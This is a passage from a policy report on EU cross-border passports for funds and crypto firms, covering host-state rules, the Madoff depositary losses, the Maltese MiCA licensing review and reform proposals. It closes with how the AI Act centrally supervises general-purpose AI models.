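Managers can sell a fund using only its official documents, but most also use leaflets, websites, emails and broadcast advertising. The European Commission found that regulators in at least six states checked or approved some or all of this material in advance if it was meant for ordinary investors. Some managers said the check could take four months, by which time the text was out of date. Regulators said it usually took a few days and at most 15 days. By 2021, seventeen authorities were telling ESMA that they made no advance checks, including those of Spain and Bulgaria, which had both been on the Commission's list. Belgium and Liechtenstein still checked as a rule, and France targeted innovative strategies and those it thought likely to be mis-sold.

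States also disagreed about what counted as marketing. Host countries differed on whether their marketing rules applied when a manager sounded out investors about a fund that did not exist yet, or answered an investor who had written in unprompted.

At least 17 states required local facilities for investors, which usually meant hiring a local bank or agent. A few gave the agent further duties. Denmark, for example, wanted it to act as the fund's legal representative, which Vandamme had thought the 1985 directive ruled out. Managers and one investor association told the European Commission that investors hardly used the facilities because they dealt with the manager online or by telephone.

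Some states also required the prospectus in one of their own official languages, which ESMA considers contrary to the 2009 directive. The requirement was still in force ten years after the directive took effect.

The 2018 assessment counted 21 states that charged foreign funds a fee. Most managers minded the amount less than the difficulty of finding out what it was, since some regulators published their fees only in the local language or not at all. Some managers never received an invoice, which could delay a launch because some host authorities wanted proof of payment before marketing began.

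Managers were fairly content with the first notification but not with the later requirements. A fund that changed its documents had to notify each host state under that state's own procedure. Leaving a market could be harder than entering it. Greece let a fund withdraw only when it had fewer than 100 investors there, and Iceland only when it had none. Managers said the lack of a clear exit made them hesitate to enter.

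The rules on changes would matter most for AI. A developer may alter a model, its safeguards or the product around it many times a year, more often than a fund amends its prospectus. If every host state handled changes differently, a single approval at launch would save the developer little.

### France, Italy and Ireland

The table shows the fees and other requirements an umbrella fund with five sub-funds would have faced to sell to ordinary investors in three host states. The fees come from the 2018 assessment and the other entries from ESMA's 2021 report.

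| | France | Italy | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | €10,000 | None | None |
| Annual fee | €10,000, from the second year | €10,000 | None |
| Advertisements | Advance review of selected funds, sample checks afterwards | Checks afterwards, according to risk; the fund must send in material for retail campaigns | No advance check |
| Local agent | Required | Required for retail sales | Required |
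| Other rules | Translation into French; marketing must match the legal documents on sustainability | Extra rules for units traded on an exchange | Extra prospectus information on local facilities and tax |
| Leaving the market | Case by case, with proof that no investors gained through marketing remain | Notice to the regulator | Notice to the regulator |

A fund that entered all three would have paid €20,000 a year in fees and needed three agents. None of the three regulators could reopen the question of whether the fund was sound, so the core of the passport did work.

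Fees did not converge under the common procedure. Between the mid-2000s and 2018, France doubled its annual charge for a single fund to €2,000, Germany cut its notification charge to €115, and Sweden stopped charging.

According to ESMA, some of these differences arise because states use options that the fund directives expressly give them, and others arise where the directives have no provisions, such as on fees or on what an advertisement must disclose about sustainability. Host states evidently did not feel bound by Vandamme's reading, under which the home state regulates such matters, except for promotion.

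### How far funds had spread by 2017

The European Commission used data from the research firm Morningstar to count where 25,313 UCITS were on sale in June 2017:

| Countries where the fund was on sale | Number of UCITS | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Home state only | 11,650 | 46% |
| Two | 4,326 | 17% |
| Three to five | 3,440 | 14% |
| More than five | 5,897 | 23% |

The share of funds on sale in at least three countries, including the home state, was therefore 37%. (The assessment's introduction gives the threshold as "more than 3", but its table includes funds sold in exactly three.) The Commission chose this threshold to exclude round-trip funds. By the same measure, the share was about 20% in 2008, so it roughly doubled in nine years while host states kept charging fees and requiring agents.

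Counting funds also understates the cross-border market, because funds sold across borders tend to be large. Cross-border funds of all types held €4.19 trillion at the end of 2016, about 30% of all fund assets in the EU. That total includes alternative funds, meaning hedge funds, property funds and everything else that is not a UCITS, but only 3% of alternative funds were on sale in three or more countries. Most of the €4.19 trillion therefore probably belonged to UCITS, which held about €8.7 trillion in total in mid-2017. By this rough estimate, close to half of UCITS money was in cross-border funds.

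The assessment also quotes figures that ESMA had gathered from national authorities, and these look much worse. In the average member state, only 22% of the UCITS based there were on sale in other countries. The figure was 85% in Luxembourg and 5% in Germany. Ireland, the second-largest base for funds, supplied no data. But German and Luxembourg funds sold in France face the same French rules, so those rules cannot explain the gap. Managers who plan to sell abroad set up in Luxembourg, which leaves Germany mostly with funds meant for the home market.

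### What the rules cost

The Commission made two estimates of the cost of selling one fund in one host state, one for a manager with its own lawyers and another for a manager that hires outside firms.

| Cost per fund and host state | First year, in-house | First year, outsourced | Each later year, in-house | Each later year, outsourced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal work and administration | €4,297 | €8,150 | €1,146 | €6,983 |
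| Local facilities | €4,930 | €4,930 | €4,930 | €4,930 |
| Regulatory fees | €1,819 | €1,819 | €2,194 | €2,194 |
| Total | €11,046 | €14,899 | €8,270 | €14,107 |

It then multiplied these averages by 11,380 cross-border funds and by 5.4, the average number of host states per fund. This gave a recurring cost to the industry of €508 million to €867 million a year.

These figures are less precise than they look, and only the regulatory fees rest on official information. For in-house legal work, two fund associations guessed that entering a country takes 50 to 100 hours. The Commission multiplied the midpoint by the hourly pay of a Luxembourg fund lawyer earning €110,000 a year. The figure for outsourced work is the average of six responses, which ranged from €1,000 to €15,000. The cost of local facilities comes from industry feedback on 15 host states.

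The Commission checked its first estimate against one from industry associations, which put the cost of regulatory barriers at 1% to 4% of a fund's expenses, or between €419 million and €1.67 billion for all cross-border funds. The two ranges overlap, but both depend on costs the industry reported while it was asking for relief from them. The legal costs also include tax advice, which is unrelated to marketing rules or local agents.

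Even if the estimate of €508 million to €867 million is right, the average investor pays little of it. The total is 0.01% to 0.02% of the assets in cross-border funds, or one or two euros a year on an investment of €10,000. Total fund expenses averaged about 1%, or €100 on the same investment.

Most of these costs are fixed, so the average understates the burden on funds that raise little money in a host state. For a fund that raises €100 million there, €8,270 a year is about 0.008% of the money. For one that raises €1 million, it is 0.8%, or 1.4% if the work is outsourced, which is more than the average fund's total charges. A manager in that position will stay out of small countries. Consistent with this, 19 of the managers who replied to the consultation sold funds in Germany, and only two sold them in Latvia or Lithuania.

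A developer of frontier models could easily afford such sums. They would matter more to smaller firms that needed the same approval, and to any developer deciding whether a small country's market was worth entering.

### Banks, taxes and habit

Add-on rules are only one possible reason why so many funds are not sold across borders. The European Commission named three others but set them aside, partly because other EU initiatives already dealt with them and partly because tax measures would have needed a different legal basis in the treaties.

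In many member states, banks and insurers were still the largest sellers of funds, and some mainly offered their own.

Some countries' tax rules also favour domestic funds. Managers reported that France and the Netherlands gave investors credit for tax withheld from a local fund's income but not from a foreign fund's. Several countries, including Austria, Germany and Italy, asked for special tax reports for local investors. Funds could also struggle to reclaim tax withheld abroad. One respondent said a claim could take ten years and use up half the expected refund. The few managers who estimated the cost of handling withholding taxes put it at between 0.01% and 0.07% of assets, at least as much as the estimated cost of the add-on rules. Most, however, said it did not generally affect where they sold funds.

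The third explanation is that investors prefer domestic and familiar funds. This reinforces the other two, because a foreign manager must spend more on advertising to become as well known as the local bank. The Commission cites research showing that investors will pay higher charges for funds they know, so a cheaper foreign fund does not necessarily win customers.

The Commission tried to separate these causes by surveying the managers of 60 funds chosen at random. Of those who answered, 77% said they would sell more across borders if regulatory barriers alone came down. But at least 69% said the same about each of the other barriers, so the survey does little to rank them. Too few managers replied for the results to be representative, according to the assessment.

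The Commission also ran a statistical analysis, which found that regulatory fees had a "limited but distinct" negative effect on the number of funds entering a country. Annual fees deterred more than entry fees did. The analysis left out the cost of lawyers and agents because there were no usable data. The Commission inferred that those costs must matter more, since managers had called fees a minor barrier, which is plausible but relies on the managers' opinions.

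The assessment's own figures show that market size matters a great deal. Estonia and Latvia charged foreign funds nothing, yet in June 2017 they had only 536 and 406 foreign funds on sale. Italy had 6,655 and France 5,542, despite charging some of the highest fees in the EU. Fees therefore cannot explain why Estonia and Latvia had so few foreign funds, though they might still have kept some funds out of France.

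The evidence shows that the add-on rules cost money and took time, and they were probably the deciding factor in whether small funds sold abroad and whether funds were sold in small countries. Nobody has shown that the rules were the main reason why 46% of UCITS were on sale only at home, and the steady growth in cross-border sales is evidence against that claim. Host-state rules could make up a larger share of the remaining barriers for AI, because developers already sell online in many countries at once and depend less on local shops and habits than fund managers do.

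It is also uncertain how much investors would gain from more foreign funds. The Commission cites research on the United States which found that established funds cut their management fees when similar funds entered the market, but that higher distribution charges cancelled out the saving.

### The 2019 reform

The EU responded in June 2019 by adopting a directive and a regulation on cross-border distribution of funds. Under Directive 2019/1160, a host state may no longer require a fund to have a physical presence or appoint a local third party. The fund must still let investors redeem units, receive payments and obtain information, but it may do so electronically. The directive also created a common procedure for leaving a market. A fund must give the home and host authorities at least a month's written notice before changing the information in its notification.

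Regulation 2019/1156 set a common standard for fund advertisements. They must be recognisable as advertisements, be fair and clear, and present risks as prominently as rewards. A host authority may still ask to see advertisements aimed at ordinary investors before the fund uses them. It then has ten working days to request changes, and it cannot make its review a condition for selling the fund. The fees an authority charges must be consistent with its overall costs. National authorities must publish their marketing rules and fees online, and ESMA must report on the rules every two years.

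The two laws removed one add-on rule and limited others. The European Commission had expected savings of about 90% on local facilities, 25% to 50% on legal work and only 5% on fees, whose level it left to the states. It forecast total industry savings of €297 million to €494 million a year, mostly from dropping the local agents.

ESMA's 2021 report cannot show whether that happened, because it was published on 30 June 2021, before the 2 August deadline for member states to put the directive into national law. Nine countries still reported that they required a local agent or representative. ESMA expected more convergence once the directive applied, but the report records national rules that the directive does not address. Portugal and Slovenia required monthly reports on marketing, Bulgaria regulated how often salespeople could telephone, and Lithuania made managers ask investors about their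 knowledge and experience.

Host authorities had some good reasons for being reluctant to give up control. Several told the Commission during its consultation that they could accept the passport without a large role for themselves only if home authorities had enough skilled staff. They pointed to firms that sold speculative currency products and binary options (all-or-nothing bets on a price) to customers in other member states. The home authority was sometimes thousands of kilometres away and did not work in the language of the advertisements. These products were not UCITS, but the same difficulty arises with any product whose buyers all live outside the country that supervises it.

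### The Commission's proposal of December 2025

On 4 December 2025 the Commission proposed to rewrite the system again, in a large package on capital markets. The European Commission's *Further development of capital market integration and supervision within the Union* (2025) blames inconsistent application of the rules and unjustified national requirements for making the passport "a theoretical possibility rather than a functional tool for many businesses". That is an overstatement for UCITS, more than a third of which were already on sale in three or more countries in 2017. It is closer to the truth for alternative funds, which the same passage covers along with stock exchanges and securities depositories.

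The proposal would change the fund rules in several ways:

- The rules on cross-border marketing would move out of the fund directives and into Regulation 2019/1156, so that states no longer write them into national law. Mondaq's *EU Commission unveils market integration package* gives the purpose as a common standard with as little gold-plating as possible.
- Host states could not add requirements of their own for marketing communications or demand to see advertisements in advance.
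- A fund would choose its host states when it applied for authorisation and could sell in all of them as soon as the home authority had authorised it and filed the documents.
- ESMA would review the largest fund groups every year together with the national authorities, and could step in when barriers or poor supervision disrupted cross-border business.

The proposal would thus merge authorisation and notification, which are separate steps under the 2009 procedure.

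In exchange, someone has to oversee the home authority, and the proposal gives much of that work to ESMA. ESMA could mediate between authorities on its own initiative and impose a binding result. According to EFAMA's *Latest Parliament report takes market integration and supervision package wrong*, ESMA could also suspend a manager's cross-border activities. National authorities would still authorise funds and supervise them day to day.

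The Commission's internal reviewers, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, had doubts about the analysis supporting the package. Their second opinion, *Impact assessment / Savings and Investments Union*, was "positive with reservations".

### What ministers and Parliament have done with it

The member states were more willing to speed up the passport than to strengthen central supervision. The Council of the EU's *Cyprus Presidency's Progress Report on the Market Integration and Supervision Package* (2026), dated 24 June, records broad support for market access upon authorisation and for removing national barriers to distribution. The states had found a compromise on advertisements, under which the EU would harmonise their content and format and host authorities could still act against them after publication. They had yet to agree whether the common standard should be detailed rules or principles,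 what counted as a marketing communication, and how funds should submit one.

ESMA's annual review of large fund groups met more resistance. A few states supported it, but there was significant interest in alternatives such as "coordination colleges", in which national authorities would work together, or better use of ESMA's existing powers. The states also asked the Council's lawyers whether several proposed articles, including a new one in the UCITS Directive, were compatible with the *Meroni* case law. These judgments, which began in 1958, limit how much discretion the EU may delegate to its agencies.

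Finance ministers agreed their position on the whole package on 9 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Savings and investments union*, 2026). The most important cross-border exchanges, securities depositories and clearing houses would move from national supervision to ESMA (The Brussels Times, *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment*, 2026). Irish finance minister Simon Harris called the deal the "biggest move in decades" (The Irish Times, *EU governments agree on long-stalled capital markets reform*, 2026).

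Mulder (2026), in *EU Friday*, a newsletter from a Brussels public-affairs firm, takes the opposite view, arguing that ministers weakened the plan because they feared losing control over their own largest financial firms. ESMA's board of supervisors, on which all the national authorities sit, could pause most decisions that pass to the new executive board. A national regulator that ESMA had overruled would thus have a seat on the body that can pause ESMA's decision.

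Luxembourg had a particular interest in the outcome, since a third of all UCITS were based there in 2017. Two days before the vote, Tageblatt's *Risiko scheint einstweilen gebannt* (2026) reported that the compromise text seemed to have averted, for the time being, some risk that the Commission's plans had posed to the country's financial centre. The finance minister, Gilles Roth, welcomed the result as a "win-win compromise" in Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on European Financial Market Integration at Ecofin* (2026). A state that profits from being a home state gains from faster access to other markets, but it could lose out if a central body starts to question its regulator's decisions.

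EFAMA, the fund industry's European association, likewise welcomes the easier distribution but opposes ESMA's reviews and suspension power, for which it sees "no properly demonstrated benefit". States and companies could respond to an AI passport in the same way, accepting quick access to every market but objecting to the central supervision meant to make that access safe.

The debate in the European Parliament has moved in the opposite direction. Parliament's three lead negotiators published draft reports in June with more than 400 amendments in total, according to MLex's *EU market integration, supervision amendments proposed by key lawmakers* (2026). Eero Heinäluoma, who leads on the directive that amends the UCITS rules, proposed that ESMA supervise fund managers directly, which goes beyond the Commission's plan. EFAMA considers this proposal even worse than the annual reviews.

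The package cannot become law until Parliament and the Council agree on a single text, and EU leaders have asked them to do so by the end of 2026. Until new rules apply, funds continue to enter host states under the 2009 procedure as amended in 2019.

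## Two disputes over trust in the home authority

Marketing rules, fees and local agents made the fund passport slower and more expensive to use, but they did not affect the home state's authorisation. In two other disputes, host states doubted whether they could rely on the home state at all. The first followed the Madoff fraud of 2008, in which funds authorised in Luxembourg and Ireland lost their investors' money. The second began in 2025 and concerns crypto-asset firms, which can enter the whole EU market with a licence from any one member state.

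### What a depositary does

A depositary holds the fund's assets and checks the manager's work. It verifies that the fund issues and redeems units lawfully and values them correctly, and that the manager's trades comply with the law. In a 2012 impact assessment, the European Commission calls the depositary the "legal conscience" of the fund. A host regulator cannot inspect a foreign fund, so it relies on the depositary, which the home authority has approved, to notice problems.

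Depositaries rarely hold all of a fund's assets themselves. According to the same assessment, the American bank State Street held assets directly in three countries and used local banks, known as sub-custodians, in 104. The UCITS rules set no conditions for such delegation. They barred a fund's manager from acting as its depositary, but the ban did not cover the firms to which either delegated work.

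### The Madoff losses

On 11 December 2008 it emerged that the New York financier Bernard Madoff had been running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with the money of later ones. LuxAlpha, a Luxembourg UCITS, had passed its investors' money to Madoff and lost about $1.4 billion. Its depositary was the Luxembourg arm of the Swiss bank UBS. Thema International, an Irish UCITS whose depositary was an HSBC subsidiary, was another victim.

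LuxAlpha had a manager and a separate depositary, as the directive required. But companies run by Madoff handled both the investing and the custody, so Madoff both chose the investments and confirmed that they existed. The European Commission thinks this is essentially why the fraud lasted so long, although American regulators, who supervised Madoff's firm directly, missed it too. An AI passport would have the same weakness if a developer and the outside evaluator of its model relied on the same contractor.

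### One directive, two kinds of liability

The directive made a depositary liable for losses that resulted from its "unjustifiable failure to perform" its obligations, or from performing them improperly. It did not settle whether a sub-custodian's loss of assets counted as such a failure by the depositary. Some member states applied strict liability, under which the depositary had to make good the loss. In others, the depositary owed nothing if it had chosen the sub-custodian with care.

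Suppose two funds, one in each kind of state, each lose €50 million of shares through the same dishonest sub-custodian. In the state with strict liability, the depositary pays the fund €50 million and then pursues the sub-custodian. In the other state, the fund has to show that its depositary chose the sub-custodian badly, and if it cannot, its investors bear the loss. Both funds have the same passport, and a saver who owned units in each would have had little reason to expect a difference.

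Strict liability could expose depositaries to losses far larger than their fees. Custody in Europe cost a fund between 0.25 and 1.25 basis points of its assets a year, according to the Commission's assessment. At one basis point (0.01%), a $1.4 billion fund would pay $140,000 a year, while a strictly liable depositary might have to replace the whole $1.4 billion.

In January 2009 the French finance minister, Christine Lagarde, complained that Luxembourg protected fund investors less well than France, where depositaries had to return lost assets. She pressed for common EU rules. Luxembourg's government replied that its law followed the directive, which was vague enough to allow either country's approach. France could not apply its own rule to Luxembourg funds sold in France, because the home state regulates a fund's structure, including the depositary's duties.

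Only Luxembourg could act against LuxAlpha. On 3 February 2009 the Luxembourg regulator struck the fund off the official list, which suspended all payments to investors, and then asked a court to liquidate it. In March 2010 a Luxembourg court ruled that investors could not sue UBS individually and had to leave the claims to the liquidators. Two years later, the European Commission reported that courts in some member states were still hearing cases on depositaries' liability for Madoff losses.

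Many victims recovered money in the United States, though the process took sixteen years. The Justice Department's Madoff Victim Fund accepted claims from people who had invested through other funds. By its final payment at the end of 2024, eligible victims had recovered almost 94% of their proven losses. Most of the money came from assets that American prosecutors had obtained from other parties to the affair.

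### UCITS V

The EU corrected the liability rule for alternative funds first, in a 2011 directive. This left ordinary savers in UCITS with less protection than professional investors in hedge funds, a gap the European Commission called "an unintended anomaly".

Directive 2014/91/EU, known as UCITS V, closed the gap. Since March 2016 a depositary that loses a security in its custody must return an identical one, or its value, without undue delay. It is liable even if a sub-custodian lost the security, and it cannot contract out of this duty. Its only defence is that an external event beyond its reasonable control caused the loss, and that it could not have avoided the consequences despite all reasonable efforts. For other kinds of loss, investors still have to show negligence or intent.

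Under the reform, a bank has to pay for lost securities whether or not anyone was careless. This made investors in host states less dependent on the home authority's vigilance, without giving those states new power over foreign funds. A model passport could similarly make developers liable under the same rule in every participating state, but harm from an AI model would be much harder to trace and value than a missing share.

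Now that the same liability rule applies across the EU, the EU is considering letting funds appoint a depositary in another member state. The finance ministers' position of October 2026 includes an optional "depositary passport" that would allow this, The Brussels Times reported. The Council of the EU's *Progress Report on the Market Integration and Supervision Package* (2026) records that a number of governments had important concerns about the passport. Others supported it on condition that the authorities involved agreed on how to cooperate and share information.

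### The crypto-asset passport

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, or MiCA, requires exchanges, brokers and custodians of crypto-assets to get a licence from a national authority. The licence lets them operate in all 30 countries of the European Economic Area without further approval, according to CryptoSlate's *European watchdog warns of ‘inadequate’ Malta crypto licensing for MiCA regulations*. Because MiCA is a regulation, every authority applies the same text, and the dispute has been about how carefully they apply it.

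Malta was the quickest, licensing two large exchanges, OKX and Crypto.com, on 27 January 2025, a few weeks after the licensing rules took effect. By July it had issued five licences, behind only Germany with twelve and the Netherlands with eleven, according to CoinGeek's *EU regulatory review criticizes Malta MiCA licensing process*. In June, a senior regulator whom Reuters did not name asked how one of the EU's smallest countries could approve so many firms so fast and still check them properly.

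Some of the speed had an innocent explanation. Malta's own licensing law for crypto firms, similar to MiCA, dated from 2018, and the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA) points to seven years of experience supervising them. An authority can decide faster on an applicant it already knows.

### ESMA's review of one Maltese licence

In April 2025 ESMA's board of supervisors ordered a peer review of how the MFSA had authorised and begun to supervise one crypto firm. ESMA published a summary on 10 July without naming the firm. According to Hogan Lovells' *MiCA CASP authorisations*, the review was also meant to guide other national authorities and to prevent regulatory arbitrage, in which firms seek out the least demanding authority.

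The Maltese news site BusinessNow.mt gives the ratings for each area:

| Area | Rating |
|---|---|
| Supervisory settings and resources | Fully meets expectations |
| Supervisory review and use of powers | Largely meets expectations |
| Authorisation process | Partially meets expectations |

The reviewers found that several "material issues" remained unresolved when the MFSA granted the licence. CoinGeek quotes their conclusion that the process "should have been more thorough".

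ESMA praised the MFSA's expertise and staffing, so its ratings do not support the suspicion that Malta had too few staff to do the job. On this evidence, a capable authority licensed a firm before it had finished its checks, and more money or training would not necessarily prevent that.

The review covered one firm at one authority, so it cannot show whether Malta was less careful than Germany or the Netherlands. ESMA evidently did not think the problem was confined to Malta, since it recommended that all authorities pay particular attention to certain aspects of an application, as Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA peer review of CASP authorisation and supervision in Malta* (2025) notes. These included how the firm was governed and whether its business model was sustainable, according to CryptoSlate.

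The MFSA welcomed the review, emphasising that the authority was "largely meeting expectations" overall and adding that this supported Malta's position as "a leading jurisdiction" for digital assets. That is a fair reading of the ratings as a whole, but it leaves out the low mark for authorisation, the one decision that every host state has to accept.

### The French threat

On 15 September 2025 the French, Austrian and Italian market authorities published a joint paper asking for changes to MiCA. According to a summary by the law firm Ashurst, they wanted crypto firms to undergo an independent cybersecurity audit before authorisation and regularly afterwards, with a common EU system for certifying the auditors. They also proposed that ESMA run a single system for offerings of new tokens. Their main institutional demand was that ESMA supervise the most important crypto firms directly.

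The head of the French authority, Marie-Anne Barbat-Layani, went further in public, saying France did not rule out blocking a firm from operating there on another state's licence. She acknowledged that this would be legally complex and a bad signal for the single market, but she wanted to keep the option.

MiCA gives host states an emergency power that is narrower than a right to refuse entry. Under Article 102, a host authority with clear grounds for suspecting irregularities must first notify the home authority and ESMA. If the home authority's measures do not stop the infringement, the host may act to protect customers, including by barring the firm from further business on its territory. The home authority can then take the disagreement to ESMA. A host that turned a firm away only because it thought the licence was too easy to get would be replacing the home authority's judgement with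 its own, which the passport is meant to prevent.

The MFSA opposed moving supervision to ESMA, arguing that it would add a layer of bureaucracy just when the EU was trying to become more competitive. It favoured closer cooperation between national authorities instead.

### From all crypto firms to ten or fifteen

The Commission took up the demand for central supervision in its December 2025 capital markets package and extended it to every crypto-asset service provider, large or small, as CMS's *EU Capital Markets Integration Proposal* explains. A new executive board of independent members at ESMA would make decisions about individual firms, according to a background paper from the Council of the EU.

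Most member states wanted ESMA to supervise only "significant" crypto firms and national authorities to keep supervising the rest. According to the Council of the EU's progress report, many states came to agree during the first half of 2026 that the number of active users should be a key test of significance. They disagreed about whether to count the assets a firm holds for its customers, and had not decided how many consecutive years a firm must meet the tests before ESMA takes over. A considerable number wanted national authorities to keep supervising investment firms, fund managers and certain other companies already supervised under different financial laws, while coordinating more closely with ESMA.

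The ministers' position of 9 October 2026 followed this narrower approach. ESMA would at first supervise only the most significant cross-border crypto firms, according to The Brussels Times. Mulder puts their number at ten to fifteen. National authorities' power to pause most of the executive board's decisions would also cover these firms. The authority that licensed an exchange would share that power with the regulators of the states where its customers are.

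A threshold based on users would cover the large exchanges that worried the three regulators. It does less to address the weakness that ESMA found in Malta, because a new firm may have few European users when it applies for a licence. A national authority would still decide whether to let such a firm into all 30 countries, and ESMA would take over only if the firm gained enough users.

The negotiations are still under way. The European Central Bank, in its financial stability review of 18 November, supported giving ESMA the power to authorise, supervise and penalise crypto firms, according to CryptoDesk's *La BCE veut placer les grandes plateformes crypto sous la supervision* (2026). Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,900 amendments to the package. Some would strengthen central supervision and others would weaken it, according to PwC Legal's *MISP moves into political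 negotiation*. ESMA's new chair, Carlo Comporti, was a commissioner at the Italian regulator, one of the three authorities that complained. EU governments appointed him for five years from 1 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU members appoint new head of European Securities and Market Authority* (2026).

### Who chooses the home state, and who pays

Both passports let a firm choose the authority that will judge it. A crypto exchange that wants German customers can apply in Malta, and a fund manager who wants French savers can set up in Luxembourg. The home state gets the jobs, fees and taxes. If its authority misses a problem, most of the people who lose money live elsewhere. Malta has a little over half a million of the EU's roughly 450 million inhabitants, so an exchange with customers spread evenly across the Union would have about one in 800 of them there.

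An authority in this position can be too lenient without being corrupt. If it turns away a doubtful firm, the home state loses all the business the firm would have brought, but if it admits the firm and things go wrong, the home state suffers only a small part of the damage. The authority also knows that the firm can apply to another member state.

It is harder to show how often this happens. In 2011 Luxembourg, France, Ireland and the United Kingdom were home to about 80% of UCITS assets, but managers may have gone there for tax reasons or for the local lawyers and administrators who specialise in funds. The European Commission found that the maximum fine for a company that broke the UCITS rules ranged from €100,000 in Germany to €10 million in another member state. In at least six states it was below €1 million, which the Commission thought was often less than a firm could gain from a breach.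 Germany was not a leading base for cross-border funds, which suggests that managers were not simply looking for the lowest penalties.

Host states' distrust can do damage even when the home authority has done its job, as their extra checks on fund notifications before 2011 showed. Central supervision avoids such duplicate checks, but it takes decisions away from careful authorities as well as careless ones. It also requires the agreement of governments that profit from being home states.

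These incentives could be stronger for frontier AI. Luxembourg has thousands of funds and doesn't depend on any one of them, but only a handful of companies develop frontier models. A small state that attracted one of these companies might find it very hard to refuse its next model. Ireland is already in a comparable position under EU data protection law, because its regulator is the lead authority for the many technology companies that have their European headquarters there.

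### The case for competition

Choice between home authorities also has advantages. A manager facing a slow or hostile regulator can go elsewhere. In the mid-2000s, authorising a fund took months in Poland but only weeks in Luxembourg. An authority that sees a lot of one type of business also becomes good at supervising it. Nobody can compare a single central supervisor with a rival, and its mistakes affect every country at once. The Council of the EU's report notes that fees from supervised firms would rise from about 35% to 65% of ESMA's budget under the Commission's plan. Those firms could not move to another EU supervisor if they thought the service poor.

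A stronger version of the argument is that competition can improve protection as well as speed. The American legal scholar Ralph Winter argued this in 1977 about the US states, which compete to have companies incorporate under their laws. In his view, if a state's law let managers cheat shareholders, investors would pay less for the shares, so managers who needed capital would choose a state with better law. By the same reasoning, a home state whose fund industry depends on foreign savers has good reason to protect its reputation. Luxembourg, for example, had far more to lose from the Madoff affair than a country that sells few funds.

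Reputation is a weaker safeguard when many states share one label. The European Commission feared in 2012 that another loss of assets would shake confidence in UCITS as a whole, so a careless home state would damage the careful ones too. Winter's argument also requires customers to be able to tell one state's protection from another's. A MiCA licence gives its holder the same rights whichever authority issued it, and few people opening an account with an exchange will know how thoroughly that authority checked the exchange's application. Firms choosing where to apply, however, can easily compare how long each authority takes.

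## The EU AI Act and central supervision of general-purpose models

The AI Act sets duties for developers of frontier models, and the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, enforces them across the Union. No member state supervises a model, so it has no home state, and its developer cannot choose an EU supervisor the way a crypto exchange can. Nobody authorises the model before release, so there is no authorisation for member states to recognise.

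The developer still gets much of what a passport would give it. The Act is a regulation, so one text applies in all 27 member states, and a company can release a model in all of them on the same day without notifying each one. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the rules cover anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based.

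### Duties without a licence

The Act's strictest rules for models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its category for the most capable ones. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in this category if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the market, must tell the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, but does not have to wait for a reply.

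All providers of general-purpose models have some paperwork to do. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) lists technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
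- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

According to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026), the risks that the European Commission counts as systemic include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

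These duties resemble the safety standards that Anderljung and colleagues proposed for a licence, but under the AI Act the developer decides whether its results are good enough for release, and the AI Office may disagree afterwards.

Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code is the nearest thing the EU has to a common standard for frontier models, but providers that follow it do not receive a certificate. Such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of compliance, according to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act that July.

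The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the article on fines for model providers took effect a year later, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### What the AI Office can do about a model

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It would normally begin by requesting documents from a provider. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's annotated online copy of the Act, covers the power to demand these and other information.

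The office can evaluate the model itself if the documents do not show whether the provider complies, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to appoint independent experts and to request access through the model's programming interface or to the source code. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that draft procedural rules would spell out access to a model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it.

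The European Commission's *Article 93* contains the corrective powers. The Commission may request that a provider:

- comply with its basic duties
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Before the Commission requests measures from a provider, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with it. The Commission can fine a provider that does not carry out the requested measures. The maximum fine for model providers is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion.

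The power to require risk reduction depends on an evaluation, so its effectiveness is limited by how well the AI Office can test a frontier model. A UCITS authority dealing with a bad fund needs accountants and lawyers, who are easier to find than people who can test frontier models.

### The 2026 amendment and its exceptions

The original Act already let the AI Office supervise an AI system if the same company had developed both the system and its underlying model. The July 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, makes that power exclusive and extends it to cases where different companies in the same group developed the system and the model. It also covers any AI system that is, or forms part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The European Parliament passed the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation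 of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

Several kinds of system stay with national authorities even when the developer built both the model and the system:

- systems related to products under the EU safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and machinery
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as safety components in electricity supply or road traffic
- systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions, within the limits of an article that leaves financial firms to their usual supervisors
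- systems used in the administration of justice.

According to the preamble, these exceptions exist mainly because some sectors already have specialised supervision. They do not apply to the platforms and search engines, for which the Commission is already the main regulator under another law.

The table applies these rules to some typical cases.

| AI system | Supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|
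| A chatbot from the company that developed the model | AI Office |
| A recruitment tool that an unrelated company builds on the same model | National authority |
| An assistant built into a very large search engine | AI Office |
| The model developer's own software for a medical device | National authority |
| The developer's chatbot in use at an unrelated company | AI Office for the developer, national authority for the company using it |
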